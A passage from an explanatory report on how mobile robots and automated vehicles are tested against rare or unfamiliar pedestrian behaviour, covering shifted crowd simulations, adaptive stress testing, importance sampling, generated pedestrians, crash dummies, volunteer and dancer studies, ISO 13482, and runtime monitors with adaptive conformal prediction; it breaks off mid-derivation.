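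The same switch to social-force pedestrians made a different task harder in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), where the robot had to follow one person among 39 others in a walled space with obstacles. The success rate of the team's method fell from 78.08% to 64.32%. The team explains that these pedestrians change speed more and bunch together when the space is crowded. In a corridor, the success rate was higher, at 89.76%. The people there split into two opposing streams, which may have made them easier to anticipate.

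How difficult an unfamiliar crowd is for a robot depends on the robot's task as well as its training. A test set can differ greatly from the training data and still be easy, so a good score on one such set is weak evidence that the robot handles unfamiliar behaviour in general.

### People who do not make way

The largest effect in the study by Yao and colleagues came from changing how people responded to the robot, which was not one of the three main shifts. They trained one version of their method with people who avoid the robot. The robot then collided in 0.93% of episodes with such people, but in 49.52% of episodes with people who ignored it. It had presumably learned to rely on others to step aside.

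The reverse arrangement worked much better. A robot trained with people who ignored it collided in 2.93% of episodes with such people and in 0.08% of episodes with people who avoided it. Yao and colleagues conclude that training with unresponsive people is more robust, because some real pedestrians are looking at their phones.

In the field studies, many people squeezed past lampposts or stepped aside to let a delivery robot through. If simulated people yield as readily, a test can miss a fault that appears only when someone does not notice the robot. A tester could report results separately for people who yield and people who do not.

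### Another team chooses the shifts

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, compared their method with that of Yao and colleagues in a similar simulator. Their main change was to replace the circular safety zones around predicted positions with ellipses, which can stretch in the direction where predictions tend to be wrong. They also created new shifts. The table again gives collision rates.

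| Condition | What the people do | CrowdNav++ | Yao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Walk between random goals | 12.40% | 2.72% | 2.24% |
| Crossing flow | 11 or 12 people cross the robot's route from both sides at 1.75 to 1.85 m/s | 39.44% | 26.80% | 21.36% |
| Merging flow | 10 to 14 people converge on the route at 1.15 to 1.55 m/s and continue along it | 35.12% | 19.92% | 13.28% |
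| Changing speed | Three-quarters of the people go from 0.8 to 1.8 times their usual speed during the episode | 45.84% | 30.08% | 24.32% |

The collision rate of Yao and colleagues' method never exceeded 13% on the shifts they chose, but it ranged from about 20% to 30% on the shifts Li and colleagues chose. The robot's performance in familiar conditions was almost the same in both papers, so the choice of shift probably accounts for most of the difference. A reader who saw only Yao and colleagues' paper would think the method fairly robust.

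Each team also chose its own test shifts and found its own method best on them. This need not involve bad faith, since researchers working on a particular weakness naturally build tests that expose it. Ellipses, for example, should help most when people cross the robot's path in one direction. Compared with circles under the same training, they reduced collisions by 4.2 percentage points in this crossing flow, but by only 0.8 points when people changed speed.

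The changing-speed test also shows why relying on a single measure is risky. The success rate of the robot that steers by social-force rules rose from 11.68% to 28.88%, but its collision rate also rose, from 21.28% to 42.40%, so reporting only the success rate would have made this look like an improvement. Both rates could rise because far fewer episodes ran out of time.

### Selecting the rarest and hardest recordings

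Instead of creating new conditions, a tester can look for difficult cases in recordings that already exist. One approach is to give each path a tail score and report errors for the highest-scoring paths. Lian, Zhang and Li (2025), in *CDKFormer*, do this for vehicles in Argoverse 2 with the formula

S = √(S_d × S_r)

Here S_d is the difficulty of a path, measured as the average error of a trained model's prediction. S_r is the path's rarity, which is high when the path ends far from six overlapping clusters fitted to the end points of all the paths. A path with a difficulty of 4 and a rarity of 0.25 gets the same tail score as one with a difficulty and rarity of 1.

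Counting the best of six predictions, the team's model had an average error of 0.75 metres on all paths, only 4% lower than QCNet's 0.78. On the 5% of paths with the highest tail scores, its error was 1.44 metres, 19% lower than QCNet's 1.77, a difference that the overall average mostly hides.

However, the score depends on which model supplies the difficulty ratings. That model and similar ones will tend to do worse on cases chosen because it failed on them. Lian and colleagues also use the score during training to give high-scoring paths more weight. Their result is good evidence that the model learned the tail of this dataset, but it doesn't show how the model would handle behaviour the dataset lacks.

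The tail may also contain less unusual behaviour than its name suggests. Among the 10% of paths with the highest scores, 73% went straight. Applied to pedestrians, the formula could overlook the man with the glove. He may end up close to where he started after turning back, just like anyone who stands still, so his rarity score would be low.

Results are easier to interpret when paths are sorted by what people do. *SceneAware* (2025) divides the paths in pedestrian benchmarks into straight, turning, highly variable and circling, and reports errors for each. The categories are broad, but a developer can see which kind of movement leads to larger errors. The number of paths in each category differs between datasets, which is one reason their overall scores are hard to compare.

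### Waymo's long-tail driving set

Waymo searched existing recordings to build *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 4,021 driving segments, each 20 seconds long, that show situations such as construction zones, debris and unusual encounters with pedestrians. It is for testing software that turns camera images directly into a path for the car. Pedestrians are one of its 11 categories, but the dataset tests how a car responds to them and does not score predictions of their movement.

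Xu and colleagues describe the selection from one batch of 6.4 million miles. Written rules and an AI model that interprets images reduced the batch to 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the miles driven. That share covers all the categories together, so any particular behaviour is much rarer.

To check that Waymo's set is unusual, the team had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate the rarity of scenes from this and other datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. Waymo's set scored highest throughout. The scores are the model's ratings of how complex, risky or uncommon a scene is, and don't measure how often such scenes occur.

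The selection can also miss relevant scenes, because its rules use labels that Waymo's software produced for detection, tracking and prediction. If that software never detected a crouching person, the pedestrian rule could not have taken that person into account. Waymo also chose some scenes by hand, which may recover a few such cases.

Scoring is also difficult because several responses to an emergency may be reasonable. If the software's path were compared with the one the recorded car took, the software would lose marks for choosing a safe alternative. Expert raters therefore marked three possible paths at a critical moment from 0 to 10, and the software's score depends on how closely its path matches the ones they rated highly. A sidewalk test could use the same method, since a robot that meets a child might reasonably stop, back away or go round.

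Waymo split the dataset into 2,037 training segments, 479 validation segments and 1,505 test segments, and it hides the final eight seconds of each test segment. Some cities appear only in the test set. The whole dataset is out-of-distribution for software trained on ordinary driving. Once software has trained on the 2,037 training segments, most of the test set is close to in-distribution because Waymo selected it the same way, except for the segments from cities that appear only in the test set.

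### Do simulated people resemble real ones?

The crowd tests use simulated pedestrians, who change direction more often than real ones. In the simulator that Yao and colleagues used, each person has a 50% chance of getting a new goal every five steps. If a step lasts a quarter of a second, as in the version by Li and colleagues, people change goals about every 2.5 seconds on average. Most people in the ETH and UCY recordings of real pedestrians walk almost straight. Sudden turns are therefore in-distribution for these robots, though they are rare in many recordings of real people.

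In other respects, the simulated people are too orderly. They always walk towards a goal, so nobody approaches the robot out of curiosity, circles it or blocks it for fun. The shifts tested by Yao, Li, Gong and their colleagues cover speed, grouping and direction of flow, but none adds behaviours that occur only because a robot is there.

The simulator also gives the robot the positions of nearby people, whom a real detector may miss. Gong and colleagues ran their method on a real robot ten times, and it completed seven runs. They attribute the failures to missed detections, misjudged obstacles and a person who walked faster than the robot could follow. The shifts in their simulation mainly changed how people move and how the space is laid out, so a good result in simulation could not have ruled out the detection failures.

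Replaying the recorded paths of real people avoids having to invent their behaviour. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues trained one robot controller on replayed paths from their videos, and others on people simulated with a social-force model or steered by a learned predictor. The controller trained on replays did best overall when they tested each one in all three kinds of crowd. In a separate simulator with reactive people, it succeeded in 81.2% of episodes, compared with 75.0% for the best competing method. It also succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on a real robot.

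Replay also distorts the test, because the recorded people cannot react to the robot. They were reacting to the person carrying the camera, who presumably got through the crowd without bumping into anyone. Each test starts and ends on that person's route, so most episodes probably contain at least one clear path. If the robot leaves that path, people may walk straight into it. The team also discarded clips in which the camera barely moved, which would exclude a crowd gathering round a stopped machine.

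### Once developers train for the test

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained four vehicle predictors on Argoverse 2, whose data comes mostly from the United States, and tested them on German roundabouts. Counting only the best of six predictions, one of them, Wayformer, had an average error of 3.21 metres, compared with 1.36 metres for a version trained only on the roundabouts.

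The team then trained the first version further on roundabout data, with a twentieth as many passes through the data as the roundabout-only version had received, and its error fell to 1.27 metres. Another model, ADAPT, was the most accurate of the four before this extra training, and Wayformer was the most accurate after it.

This is encouraging for operators, because a modest amount of local data may be enough to adapt a predictor to a new city. But it also means that the roundabouts no longer test how the model handles something new. The same would happen to the rushing pedestrians of Yao and colleagues if developers added fast walkers to their simulators. Adding them would be a sensible safety improvement, but a better score on the old test would then show only that the robot had learned about fast walkers.

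Keeping the test data secret slows the software's gradual adaptation to the test but doesn't stop it, because developers still see their scores, keep the designs that do well and drop the rest. An outside body could limit this by choosing the distribution shift after the developer has frozen the software, running the test once and using a different shift next time.

Testing on several withheld places or behaviours would be better than testing on one. When Schumann and colleagues split Argoverse 2 at random in nine different ways, the ranking of some models changed with the split. This happened without any deliberate shift, so a small lead on a single shifted test could easily be due to chance.

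The number of episodes limits what even a well-chosen test can establish. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every possible shift. Even for a single shift, 1,250 episodes without a collision would show only that the collision rate is below about 1 in 400. The sidewalk fleet in the earlier example needed a failure rate below 1 in 4,000 for unseen kinds of behaviour, and demonstrating that would take about 12,000 episodes without a failure. Even then, the result would apply on the street only if the withheld behaviours were about as difficult as the ones nobody has thought of.

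## Rare behaviour produced by simulation and by staging

A test on a withheld behaviour needs examples of it, and the recordings may contain only a dozen. Priisalu (2023) notes in *Modelling Pedestrians in Autonomous Vehicle Testing* that pedestrians mostly keep to the sidewalk, and that collisions are even rarer in datasets than in traffic. Waiting for more examples is slow, and asking people to step in front of a moving vehicle is dangerous. Developers therefore produce the encounters themselves, in simulation or on a test site.

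### Searching for a likely collision

In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls a simulated pedestrian and tries to make the robot hit them. If only collisions counted, the program could simply throw the pedestrian under the wheels. It therefore loses points for movements that a real person would be unlikely to make. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer supplies the robot's software, a simulated place and a model of how pedestrians usually move.
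2. At each time step, the program chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and, in many versions, the errors in the robot's sensor readings.
3. The simulator moves the pedestrian, and the robot's software responds to what its sensors report.
4. The program loses points according to how unusual its choice was under the pedestrian model.
5. After a collision, or when time runs out, the program adjusts its choices and tries again.

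Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method from aircraft collision avoidance to cars. Their simulated car approached a crosswalk at about 25 mph while one or two pedestrians were about to cross. The points were:

- 0 for a collision
- −log(1 + M) for each time step before the end
- −10,000 − 1,000 × d if time ran out without a collision

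Here M measures how far a choice departs from the expected one, relative to the variation the pedestrian model treats as normal. The distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian is d. The expected choice was no acceleration, so the typical pedestrian in this model moves exactly as the constant-velocity model predicts.

The search found collisions in all three set-ups. In the first, a pedestrian turned towards the car while crossing, and in the third, one of two pedestrians did much the same. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrians for these two collisions and say they give the car's designer nothing to improve. In the second set-up, the pedestrian started further from the road and kept walking. The car hit them because its software ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. This fault was the most useful discovery, and ordinary behaviour exposed it, as in Tempe.

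Koren and colleagues also compared two search methods. A neural network that learned which movements to choose needed 800,000 to 1 million simulator steps, while a tree search needed 1.85 million to 1.6 billion.

The scoring formula can lead the search to rank a collision with one very unusual choice above a collision with many slightly unusual ones. Ten choices with M = 1 carry a total penalty of 6.9 points, while a single choice with M = 10 carries a penalty of 2.4. Under the bell-shaped distribution in the pedestrian model, however, the ten small departures are more than a billion billion times as probable as the single large one. The "most likely" collision is therefore only the one that scores best under this particular formula. This may do little harm with pedestrians, since a man who turns back for a glove does make one abrupt movement, but neither the formula nor the distribution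 comes from observing people.

The original method also tends to find unavoidable collisions and to find the same kind repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) addresses this by adding knowledge about driving to the scoring.

### Searches on commercial trucks and robots

Engineers have used adaptive stress testing on aircraft systems, cars, electric ferries and planners built on language models, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026). Most of the driving studies used simple research software, which is easier to make fail than a commercial product.

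Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used a trained search program to look for failures in the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. A simulated car cut in front of the truck, and the program altered where the truck perceived the car to be. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, whereas the program's errors caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. The 94.6% figure measures how good the program is at causing crashes and does not estimate how often the truck would crash. By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs show only that the collision rate is below about 1 in 670 under the assumed sensor errors.

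The collisions it found were also very similar. A second method, which generates sets of sensor errors and keeps the most dangerous for further training, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and required less improbable errors. Ranking the methods by number of crashes would therefore favour the first, despite its repetitive results. In four of the second method's nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

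The truck study disturbed a vehicle's perception, so it is evidence that such searches work on good software but not that they find realistic pedestrian behaviour. The same applies to *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), in which a search program called Surrealist generated difficult scenes for robots made by ANYbotics. These scenes cut the success rate of one experimental navigation program to 40.3%. An engineer at the company said that Surrealist had already produced every failure he had seen, which is useful evidence of realism. But engineers worried that the simulation handled sensor noise and moving objects poorly, and that real obstacles are seldom cubes and cylinders.

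In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a study with the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics, Wu, Lu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to plan how people would move around a robot in a simulated warehouse. The model, which interprets text and images, was given a labelled map of the warehouse and the robot's route. It described a scene, assigned tasks to two workers and chose the points they would walk through. After each simulation, it received the positions of the robot and the workers and revised the workers' routes to bring them closer to the robot.

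Wu and colleagues compared this with the same model working without feedback or a memory of earlier scenes. When the aim was to cause collisions, feedback increased the number of collisions the robot was responsible for on all five routes, from 0.7 to 8.0 on one and from 1.2 to 1.3 on another. The counts also varied widely when the team repeated its most effective scenes 30 times, so a single run without a collision is weak evidence that the robot can handle a dangerous scene.

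### Turning an exaggerated sample into a real rate

A search can show that a failure is possible, but a developer also needs to know how often it will happen. Importance sampling estimates this by simulating a rare behaviour far more often than it occurs in reality, then correcting the result for the difference.

Suppose that one person in 100,000 turns back at close range. A developer who simulates people at their natural frequencies would need about 100 million encounters to include 1,000 such people. Instead, the developer makes one simulated person in 100 turn back, 1,000 times the natural rate, and runs 100,000 encounters. About 1,000 people turn back, and the robot touches 50 of them.

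Each result then receives a weight

w = p / q

where p is the behaviour's natural frequency and q is its frequency in the simulation. For people who turn back, w is 1/1,000, so the 50 contacts count as 0.05. Dividing by 100,000 encounters gives a rate of one contact in 2 million.

This is the contact rate from turning back alone. If the other 99,000 encounters produced no contacts, by the rule of three we can conclude only that their contact rate is below about one in 33,000. The developer would have to exaggerate other dangerous behaviours too, or run many more ordinary encounters.

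The calculation also depends on p. The table shows what happens if the developer assumes one person in 100,000 but the true frequency is different. The last column uses the earlier example of a fleet with 50,000 encounters a day.

| True frequency of turning back | Correct weight | Actual rate of contact | Time between contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/10,000 | 1 in 20 million | 400 days |
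| 1 in 100,000, as assumed | 1/1,000 | 1 in 2 million | 40 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1/100 | 1 in 200,000 | 4 days |

More simulation does not correct this error. With 50 contacts, chance makes the estimate uncertain by about 28% either way. Simulating 5,000 contacts would reduce this to about 3%, but the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten. If better observations become available, the developer can recalculate the weights without repeating the simulation. A behaviour that the simulation leaves out contributes nothing to the estimate, however common it is on the street.

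A wrong frequency can lead a developer to choose the more dangerous software. In the earlier comparison of versions A and B, version A did less harm because 1,000 people in a million turned back. If the true number were below about 175, version B would do less harm.

Someone therefore has to measure how often people do these things, and the sidewalk studies were too small for that. *RADIUM* (2024), a study of robot failures, points out that importance sampling also becomes harder as the number of variables grows, because failures occupy a smaller part of the search space. A person's speed, timing, posture and distance, along with the lighting and the crowd, may all have to take particular values before the robot fails. A few runs with large weights can then determine most of the estimate.

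### Training on near misses

Researchers at the University of Michigan have made dangerous situations more frequent than in real driving, for both testing and training. In one set-up, a real car drives on the university's Mcity test track while its software receives data about virtual road users. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the team trained virtual drivers to create rare, challenging situations, using driving data after removing everything irrelevant to safety. University of Michigan's *Crash-prone Ann Arbor intersection is basis for driving simulation* describes a related simulation based on sensor data from a busy roundabout. This simulation is part of a testing system that makes safety-critical events 1,000 times as frequent as in real driving.

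The university's figures for the reduction in test miles differ. That article gives 99.99%, while Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) gives 99.9%. Of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, the first figure would leave 27,500 and the second 275,000.

In the 2026 release, Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training a car to handle one danger makes another appear. His team found that training works better when it includes near misses as well as crashes, as Liu and Feng had proposed. Liu says that near misses are 1,000 times as common as crashes in simulated testing. The ratio seems to be much lower in real driving, since *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) cites a large study of American drivers that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. The ratio also depends on how close an event must be to count as a near miss.

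A Michigan Engineering release reports a 90% improvement in safety performance on the test track, and "up to 90%" in a picture caption. It does not define safety performance or give the baseline. The figure could mean 90% fewer crashes than the same software had before the extra training, or than software trained only on crashes, or it could be based on a score that combines several measures. Even if it means 90% fewer crashes in dangerous test situations, the improvement on ordinary roads would depend on how often each situation occurs there.

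Sidewalk robots could learn from near misses too, but only if developers check who prevented the collision. In the field studies, pedestrians often prevented it. A robot that learned to treat such cases as its own successes might come to rely on people to make way, as one simulated robot in the study by Yao and colleagues apparently did.

### Pedestrians and scenes from generative models

In most crowd simulators, everyone follows similar rules and a researcher specifies each scene by hand. Since 2024, several teams have used language models for part of this work. In *SocRATES* (2024), a language model writes each pedestrian a behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions that may, for example, have the person wait until the robot makes a certain gesture.

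*GROVE* (Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2026) generates a whole scene from a sentence, such as a request for seven people to queue at a hospital reception. A language model identifies the relevant rooms and writes the behaviour trees, a route planner keeps people from walking through walls, and social-force rules control how they avoid one another and the robot. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) relies less on written instructions. Its diffusion model turns random noise into a path step by step, and a separate controller makes simulated bodies follow the path.

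*PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study for robot testing. The researchers used 600 invented personal profiles, with details such as time pressure, patience, trust in technology and mobility. They used Gemini 3.7 Flash to simulate each person's choices in eight standard encounters with a robot and their ratings of preferences such as how much space they wanted. A fixed formula converted the answers into seven numbers, including walking speed, reaction delay and willingness to yield.

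The team then tested three ways of steering a robot in identical scenes with different groups of people. In one experiment, it kept the same 202 profiles and changed only their time pressure, giving everyone a deadline. This reversed 22.4% of the pairwise rankings of steering methods by average pedestrian delay, but only 8.6% of those by the robot's travel time. A company that measures only delivery times could therefore miss a change that makes its robot delay pedestrians more.

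Across all groups, the robot that moved aside early and waited hit pedestrians in 5.4% of runs, more than twice the rate of either alternative. As in West Hollywood, a robot that tries to give way can still get in people's way.

Tan and colleagues gave the robot each person's exact position, so their tests don't show whether it would detect someone crouching. Generated sensor data could help test that. Waymo's world model, announced in February 2026 and built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates camera and lidar data for scenes that the company's cars have never recorded. However, a generated pedestrian may look convincing without moving as a real one would.

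### Varied or realistic?

Generated behaviour can be varied but unrealistic, and the variety itself can be superficial. In the PAL Robotics study, feedback made the written descriptions of scenes and tasks more diverse on every route. But when the aim was to cause collisions, it made the movements of the robot and workers less diverse on all five routes. On one route, the team's measure of variety in movement fell from 55.7 to 27.0. For example, a worker checking stock and a worker fetching a parcel may be described differently but follow almost the same path.

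Some methods reward variety directly. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes a crowd model that gives each simulated person a hidden code and trains a second network to identify the code from the person's path. This encourages simulated people with different codes to move differently, but does not by itself make them move like real pedestrians. According to the survey, simulated crowds may still miss rare interactions and unexpected reactions.

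Nguyen and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5, judge realism by scoring 64 screenshots out of 10. In the queuing scenes, *GROVE* scored 6.86 for matching the written request, compared with 2.83 for the better of two earlier methods. For plausibility, its lead was only 7.43 to 7.17. The team cites research in which such scores agreed well with human judgement, but that research concerned indoor scenes. Screenshots also can't show how people move, such as how quickly someone in a queue steps back from a robot.

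*PopNavShift* acknowledges a different weakness, which is that it did not calibrate the link from profile to movement against real people. Its results also depend on the rules for walking. In a smaller set of scenes, 10.5% of the rankings by average delay reversed under one set of rules and 35.2% under another. Both results support the conclusion that the population matters, but neither figure is an estimate for a real street.

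The formula also excludes much of the behaviour one might expect from the simulation. Walking speeds range from 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second, so no one runs as a child might. Profiles with mobility needs have lower speed limits, but the simulated people are all discs, with no wheelchairs or canes. A profile could describe someone who propels a wheelchair backwards, but that person would still move like a slow walker in the simulation.

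Comparing simulated behaviour with real outcomes gives stronger evidence. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) tested a new model in 10,000 attempts to cross a road. The simulated pedestrians collided with a vehicle in 7.5% of attempts, compared with 23.3% for the standard pedestrian in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This is a clear improvement, but the rate is still unrealistically high, since a person who crossed ten roads a day at that risk would be hit about five times a week. A car could do badly in such a simulation because the pedestrians are reckless.

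Replaying a real person's path can expose faults in the simulator. Wang and colleagues replaced their robot with the recorded path of the person who had carried the camera. That person had presumably walked through the crowd without incident, yet the simulator registered a collision in 28% of episodes, 21% with pedestrians and 7% with fixed objects. The positions taken from the video may have been inaccurate, or the simulator may have treated people as wider than they are. Either way, this result makes the robot's 3.7% rate of collisions with pedestrians hard to interpret.

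How realistic simulated people need to be depends on the developer's purpose. They can help find a fault as long as a real person could do what they did, which an engineer can often judge by watching a replay. To estimate a collision rate, they must also do each thing as often as real people do and react to the robot in the same way. One direct check would be to withhold recordings of unusual encounters, such as the family that circled a robot in Pittsburgh, and see whether the generator produces anything similar. None of the generators described here has passed such a test.

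### Dummies and crash tests

A dummy lets a tester repeat a dangerous movement at full speed. Like the child dummy in Euro NCAP's tests, it is useful for testing detection and braking if it looks like a person to the sensors. But it follows a set path and cannot hesitate, dodge or become curious, so it is a poor way to test how a robot and a person respond to each other.

Crash tests measure how severe the harm is when a robot fails to avoid someone, which is s(b) in the formula for expected harm. In tests published in 2022, Diego Paez-Granados and Aude Billard drove a service robot into an adult dummy and a child dummy at 3.1 metres per second (about 11 km/h). They estimated a 50% risk of serious chest injury for the child and a 33% risk of a broken shin for the adult. The fall afterwards could also cause severe head injuries in both. Reducing the impact speed to below 1.5 metres per second,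 or covering the robot with absorbent material, brought the estimated risks from the impact below 5%.

The relevant speed is the robot's speed relative to the person. A delivery robot travelling at 6 km/h moves at about 1.7 metres per second, so if a child runs into it head-on at 3 metres per second, they collide at about 4.7 metres per second. The collision would exceed the limit of 1.5 metres per second even if the robot were stationary. Padding helps when the robot cannot avoid the child.

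*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes a simpler physical test of a park-cleaning robot on artificial grass in Stuttgart. The robot detected most objects, including a child standing up, but missed the leg of a charcoal grill. The robot's camera had no safety rating, so the team could not count its collision avoidance as a certified safety function. The researchers also drove a robot into force-measuring devices of varying stiffness to estimate how far it would press into different parts of the body.

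### Volunteers and the limit on staged danger

Unlike dummies, volunteers can react to a robot. *RESONATE* (Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of steering a wheeled robot in eight situations, with five runs of each combination. In one situation, a volunteer played a curious person who followed the robot's movements and blocked its path from about half a metre away.

The robot reached its goal in 37 of the 40 runs with the curious person, but in only 27 of 40 when it had to turn into a narrow passage as someone came out. Blocking was therefore one of the easier tasks in this experiment. But the volunteer was an adult who followed instructions and kept a steady distance, whereas the boys in Pittsburgh pushed the robot there and pressed their hands against it. Six of the steering methods succeeded in all five of their runs with the curious person, but for each this is compatible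 with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

The robot collided with a volunteer in seven of the 320 runs. Trepella and colleagues had limited the robot to 0.6 metres per second, or about 2 km/h. At 6 km/h, the speed of a delivery robot, it would hit with nearly eight times the energy. Each volunteer wore a tracking frame around the neck, and cameras in the room supplied everyone's position, so the experiment tested planning but not detection.

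Volunteers are seldom typical of the public. The 30 in *RESONATE* were aged 20 to 40, 76% were men, and most had some familiarity with robots. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) used ten men with an average age of 22.9. Its video also shows a pedestrian deliberately challenging a robot that is trying to overtake, but this was a demonstration outside the controlled trials. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 20 of the 32 participants already knew mobile robots, and the researchers expected a bias in the robots' favour.

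Recruiting more widely would help, but for ethical reasons researchers could still stage unusual behaviour with people only when a failure would do little harm. They cannot run a robot at full speed towards a person to find out whether it will stop. They have to tell volunteers about the risks, and someone who expects a robot to misbehave is harder to surprise. Young children cannot give informed consent, and a parent's permission would not justify exposing them to a serious collision.

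Developers can avoid part of this problem by staging parts of the encounter separately. Volunteers can crouch, stumble or turn back in front of a stationary robot, which provides data for the detector and the predictor. Developers can then use dummies to test braking at full speed. They can also use a real robot with virtual people, as on the Michigan track. None of these methods shows how a startled person would respond to the robot's next move.

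### Dancers who touched the robots

Professional performers can safely do things that most volunteers cannot. For *Somatic Safety*, Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2025) held five three-day workshops in which dancers explored physical contact with robots. The team included four professional dancers, some of them disabled, and eight researchers. Most of the work used two linked robot arms. One dancer moved the first arm by hand, and the second arm copied the movement while another dancer responded to it.

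Coventry University gave ethical approval before the workshops began. The team agreed which parts of the arms were safe to touch and assigned a person to each arm's emergency stop button. Some decisions were still difficult. In one improvisation, a dancer turned their back on an arm and it briefly struck them. The person at the button was worried but did not press it, because she trusted the dancer's skill. The dancer later described the improvisation as one of their best moments with the robot.

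A more dangerous moment came while nobody was dancing, when the team replayed a recorded movement on the wrong arm. A dancer was sitting back on cushions with their prostheses removed. The arm swung towards the dancer's legs, and the operator stopped it close to their thigh. For about ten seconds beforehand, people in the room had shown growing concern through glances, movements and noises, but nobody had given a warning aloud. The cushions, which the team had added for comfort and safety, may have made it harder for the dancer to escape.

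The same person can therefore be an expert at avoiding a robot one minute and unprepared the next. A test in which actors know the robot is about to move covers only the first case. The dancers also disliked how the arms froze without warning at their limits, and Benford and colleagues suggest that robots should resist gradually before they stop. The equivalent for a sidewalk robot might be to slow down visibly before a fail-safe stop, giving people behind it time to react.

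The workshops help identify which situations to test. One dancer appeared to wobble on their prostheses and put a forearm on the moving arm, and few engineers would think to simulate a person leaning on a robot for balance. Because the dancers were skilled and the arms were fixed in place, the workshops cannot show how often the public will touch robots or what a 35 kg delivery robot would do in response.

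### What ISO 13482 requires

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work close to people outside factories. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servant robots and robots that carry people. ISO has since drafted a revision that extends it to service robots more generally. Like ISO 21448 for road vehicles, the standard relies on the developer to assess risks and does not list every situation the robot must handle.

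Under the 2014 edition, the manufacturer has to identify hazards, including collisions and wrong decisions by the robot, and reduce the risks. It should do this first through the design, then through protective measures such as speed limits and stops, and finally through instructions and warnings. The assessment has to include reasonably foreseeable misuse. After the studies in Osaka and Pittsburgh, a manufacturer could hardly argue that it is unforeseeable for children to block or push a robot.

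The standard does not prescribe which unusual behaviours to test or how many people to test them with. One manufacturer could therefore assess the risk from children with a single dummy that walks straight ahead, and another with hundreds of varied encounters. Instructions are also of little use in a public place, because passers-by never receive the manual.

In 2021, Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard published an analysis of gaps in the 2014 edition's coverage of mobile robots in public spaces, and called for a new standard. Public spaces are difficult because a robot in a station meets thousands of strangers, whereas one in a home or care facility has known users who can learn how it behaves.

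Newer rules address part of this problem. ISO 31101, from 2023, requires organisations that provide services with robots to manage safety during operation, so responsibility continues after the manufacturer's assessment. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse and, for machines whose behaviour evolves after sale, the hazards this could create. Neither specifies how many rare human behaviours a robot must be tested against before it goes into service.

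## Detecting unfamiliar behaviour while the robot is moving

No dataset or test covers everything people do, so some engineers want the robot to detect when its predictions are failing and act more cautiously. When the man with the glove turns back, the robot can detect that he is not where it predicted, even if nobody in its training data turned back.

### Watching images or watching predictions

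One kind of monitor checks whether a camera image or laser scan resembles the training data. It may react to fog, a costume or a crouching figure before any prediction has failed. But it may miss a man who turns back, because he looks like any other pedestrian in each image.

The other kind compares the paths people took with the paths the software predicted. It reacts to the man who turns back and ignores someone in a strange costume who walks normally. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue for this kind because a planner acts on predicted paths, so a bad forecast can cause harm even when the scene looks familiar. In their example driving sequence, prediction errors jumped between a low and a high level while the number of road users and their speeds hardly changed.

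The drawback is that the robot has to wait three seconds to score a three-second forecast in full. De Vita and colleagues avoid the wait by testing the software on movement it has already observed. The software predicts the second half of that path from the first half, then calculates how much training on the result would change the network. A large change suggests unfamiliar movement.

On driving data from new cities and new weather, this score ranked an unfamiliar case above a familiar one 71% of the time. A score based only on forecast error did so 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. One possible reason is that rain or a new city does not always make vehicles harder to predict, in which case a monitor that uses only prediction errors would have nothing to detect.

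### A safety radius that grows after a miss

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a safety margin. In its basic form, a developer collects a predictor's errors on known data and finds the distance that 90% of them stay within. The robot then draws a circle of that radius around each predicted position. About 90% of people will end up inside their circles, provided that the new data resemble the old, a condition that a distribution shift undermines.

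Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the margin continually in response to misses. They tested the idea on share prices, where it kept close to its target through the 2008 financial crisis and a fixed margin did not. Yao and colleagues adapted it for robots, with a radius in metres that follows the rule

r_new = r_old + γ × (m − α)

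Here m is 1 if the person ended up outside the circle and 0 if they were inside, α is the target miss rate, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05 metres, a miss adds 0.045 metres to the radius and a hit removes 0.005 metres. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the radius settles where about one forecast in ten misses. The rule doesn't require a list of behaviours or an assumption about why a forecast failed.

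However, it is slow. If a child zigzags so unpredictably that every forecast misses for three seconds, at four updates a second, the twelve misses add only 0.54 metres.

Adding up the rule over T updates shows what it can guarantee:

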